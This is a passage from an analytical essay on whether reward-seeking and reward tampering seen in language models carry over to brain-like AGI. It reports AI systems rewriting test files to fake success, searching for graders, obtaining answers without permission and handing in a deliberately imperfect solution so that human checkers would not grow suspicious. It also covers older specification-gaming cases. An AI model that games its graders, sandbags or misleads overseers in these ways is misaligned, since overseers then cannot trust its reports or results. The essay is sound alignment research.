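In small grid worlds like the one with rocks and diamonds, ordinary reinforcement learners can stumble on ways to tamper with their rewards, much as rats did by pressing the lever wired to their brains. But researchers built these opportunities into the environment, so the experiments are weak evidence of how often an agent would find one its designers had overlooked.

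Language models have found ways on their own to influence a grader's input through the outside world. Two cheating models from Redwood learned to rewrite the files that tested their code, so the grader received a false report of success.

According to Højmark and colleagues, both early and late versions of o3 looked for the grader in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. An agent that knows exactly what a grading script checks is better placed to fool it, although reading the script is not tampering. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that one of its Claude Mythos models obtained the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

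In that case, the model took into account a second check by people, who could overrule the automatic score. A mouse can't plan around the gut's check on its hunger in this way.

In a brain-like design such as Byrnes's, the steering subsystem must also receive predictions from the learned system. None of these systems has that internal connection. A code grader, for example, receives only a file, so experiments on graders can't show whether an agent would learn to mislead its own steering subsystem by choosing what to think.

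### Whether results from language models transfer

Byrnes usually replies to evidence from language models that these models get most of their abilities from imitation. They learn to predict what a person would write next, and then write it. In *The technical alignment problem*, he calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and says that nothing in biology works this way. Someone who watches a neighbour shout at a dog learns to expect shouting, but doesn't automatically start to shout. A brain-like AGI would use its predictions only to model the world, and would choose its actions by its evaluator's scores.

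Byrnes makes this argument mainly against optimists. A language model asked to remove memory errors from a program doesn't usually delete the whole program, even though that would technically satisfy the request. He attributes this common sense to imitation and doesn't expect a brain-like AGI to have it. But if language models and brain-like AGI are too different to compare, alarming results from language models shouldn't transfer to brain-like AGI either. The o3 versions, for instance, had read about graders before they received their first reward.

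The best reply is that the o3 experiment compares a model with an earlier version of itself. Both had learned from the same text and differed mainly in the amount of reinforcement learning. Imitation may explain why the model had the concept of a grader, but not why the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A brain-like AGI that learned about the world would eventually acquire the concept too, and its rewards might then have a similar effect.

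The reply is weaker if the starting point affects where that push leads. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how training can strengthen habits more when they are already common at the start. A language model begins reinforcement learning with habits copied from people. A brain-like AGI would begin with almost random ones and, as in Turner's original argument, might settle on other goals before it understood what a grader was.

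Evidence from systems that never imitated anyone fills part of this gap. The CoinRun agents started with no prior training and still learned the wrong goal. Byrnes gives older examples of gaming, including a Tetris player that avoided losing by pausing the game forever and an image-recognition program, found by automated search, that worked out the labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive. These systems were far too simple to reason about their graders, so they support the general worry about gaming more than the specific one about reward-seeking.

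If Byrnes is right that imitation makes language models better behaved, their bad results should transfer to systems trained without imitation more readily than their good ones. A language model that breaks promises to please its grader, despite learning from a great deal of human writing, would be a warning about systems without that advantage. But the model also learned from that writing what graders are and how people cheat them. No experiment has yet separated the good habits from the bad ideas that a model picks up from human text.
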